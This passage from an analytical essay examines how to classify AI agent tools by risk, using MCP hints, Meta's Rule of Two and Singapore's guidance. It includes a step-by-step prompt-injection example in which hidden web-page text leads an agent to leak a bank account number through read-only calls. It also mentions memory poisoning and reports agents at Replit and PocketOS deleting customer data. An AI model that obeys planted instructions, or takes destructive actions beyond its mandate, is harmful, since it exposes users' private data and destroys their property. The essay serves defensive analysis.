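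MCP's current hints don't supply those labels. The hint for open-world tools corresponds roughly to A, and the read-only hint to part of C, but none of the four hints shows whether a tool gives access to private data. The trust and sensitivity labels proposed by GitHub and OpenAI would supply some of the missing information. Meta suggests that developers declare a Rule of Two configuration for each tool, so that the agent's software could allow a call, block it or hold it for approval.

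The rule has other limits, some of which Meta acknowledges. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It also suits some products badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions. The rule applies to each session separately, but the effects of one session may carry over into another. IMDA's list of concerns about OpenClaw includes "memory poisoning", in which an attacker gets an agent to store hostile or false information that it will use later. An agent that reads a hostile page on Monday and saves a note from it could follow that note on Tuesday, in a session that appears to have only two of the properties.

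### Two worked examples

If a tool's description reads "permanently deletes a storage volume and everything on it", that sentence is enough to class the tool. It is destructive under MCP's hints. Under Singapore's guidance it is irreversible, so a person should approve it.

Dayos, a company that automates office software, uses a more detailed test, which IMDA describes. Before its agent began to handle IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the lowest tier, about 60 per cent of requests, without an engineer. This tier includes password resets. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the last 10 per cent, which include security changes and updates to live systems. This is the company's own account and gives no error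 rates, so it suggests that such sorting is practical but doesn't show that the tiers are right.

Deleting a volume would score badly on the first two of Dayos's questions, but a person could easily review it because people seldom delete volumes. A 48-hour delay like Railway's changes the answer to the second question, and an engineer's approval might then be enough, or more than the action needs. The class depends on how the service works as well as on the tool's name, but anyone at the service could have worked it out in advance.

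Now take a tool called "read web page". It changes nothing, so its author can honestly label it read-only, and many clients would run it without asking. Suppose the agent also has a tool for searching the user's mailbox, which is read-only too. The user asks for a summary of an article, and the following happens:

1. The agent opens the page, which contains text that the user can't see.
2. The hidden text instructs the agent to find the latest bank statement in the mailbox and then open a certain web address with the account number added to the end.
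3. The agent searches the mailbox. The client sees a read-only call and does not ask.
4. The agent opens the address. The client again sees a read-only call.
5. The attacker's server records the address it received, which includes the account number.

The agent used only two tools and never sent an e-mail or altered a file. It still sent out private data, because requesting a web page passes the page's address, which can contain data, to whoever runs the site. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that the user never sees this kind of attack. Meta's three labels show what the read-only label leaves out.

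| Tool | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive system or private data | C: changes or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete storage volume | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read web page | Yes | No | Yes, through the address it requests |
| Search mailbox | Yes, from strangers' messages | Yes | No |

The page-reading tool and the mailbox search each satisfy the Rule of Two alone, but together they have all three properties, so a client that applied the rule would ask for approval. This works only if someone has noticed that reading a page can also send information. Meta had noticed, since its travel assistant may open only addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent has put together itself.

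The table also shows that the tool for deleting volumes passes the test on its own. An agent that never read anything untrustworthy could still use it to delete a customer's data by mistake. The agents at Replit and PocketOS went wrong without an attacker, so the Rule of Two would not have helped either customer much. A company needs a class for single calls that are dangerous as well as a rule for combinations.

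### Harms that people notice

Jason Lemkin knew within hours or days that his database was gone, and PocketOS almost certainly noticed the loss of its own. But Yandex linked people's browsing to its apps for eight years before researchers found out. A deletion makes a good focusing event because it is sudden and has an obvious victim, whereas copying can go unnoticed because the original data stays in place.

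The theft in the second example would be closer to Yandex's practice than to Replit's accident, because the user would get the summary they asked for, their mailbox would look unchanged, and the only trace would be one web request among many. Companies that wait to see harm before they restrict such combinations may act long after it has begun. IMDA recommends that organisations log what agents do, with priority for high-risk activities such as updating databases and moving money. The deletion would be easier to find in such a log than the theft, because both calls in the theft look like reading.

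### A claim to test

These examples suggest that companies can classify single destructive calls in advance, but tend to learn about dangerous combinations from incidents. Both claims can be checked against dates.

So far, the danger of letting agents take destructive actions has been recognized before the harm occurred. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to ask users before taking actions with real-world effects. MCP had a hint for marking destructive tools in March 2025, four months before the deletion at Replit. Singapore issued guidance on deleting data about three months before the deletion at Railway. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, so it knew the danger too.

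The second half is too strong. Willison and Meta described the dangerous combination in general terms, and Meta supported its rule with hypothetical examples, not an actual theft. Researchers had demonstrated the attack with a planted calendar entry. Google and several Singaporean agencies also tested computer-operating agents against a hostile chatbot, and IMDA reports that in some runs the agent went to arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot told it to. People did learn about the combination from attacks, but these were staged, and nobody had to lose any data.

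The Email-Bot example further weakens the second half. If its maker requires approval for every outgoing message, the attack fails, and that is an ordinary rule about a single call. A combination is hard to class in advance mainly when the damaging step looks harmless, as opening a web page does. Tencent's approval rule for network requests would have caught that step, but with many more prompts, which is what makes companies reluctant.

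The evidence better supports the narrower claim that companies and researchers can identify both kinds of danger before harm occurs, but companies are slower to enforce limits on combinations by default. Enforcement needs labels that most tools lack, and it interrupts work that is usually harmless. There is still too little evidence to show that only a real theft would change this. The two deletions were real incidents, while Email-Bot is invented and the other attacks were demonstrations.

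To settle the matter, investigators could take the labels and rules that existed the day before each future incident and ask whether a check on single calls would have stopped it, or only a check on the whole set of tools. The narrower claim would gain support if MCP clients began limiting tool combinations by default only after a publicised theft, and lose support if labels such as those GitHub and OpenAI proposed became the basis of a default control before any such theft.
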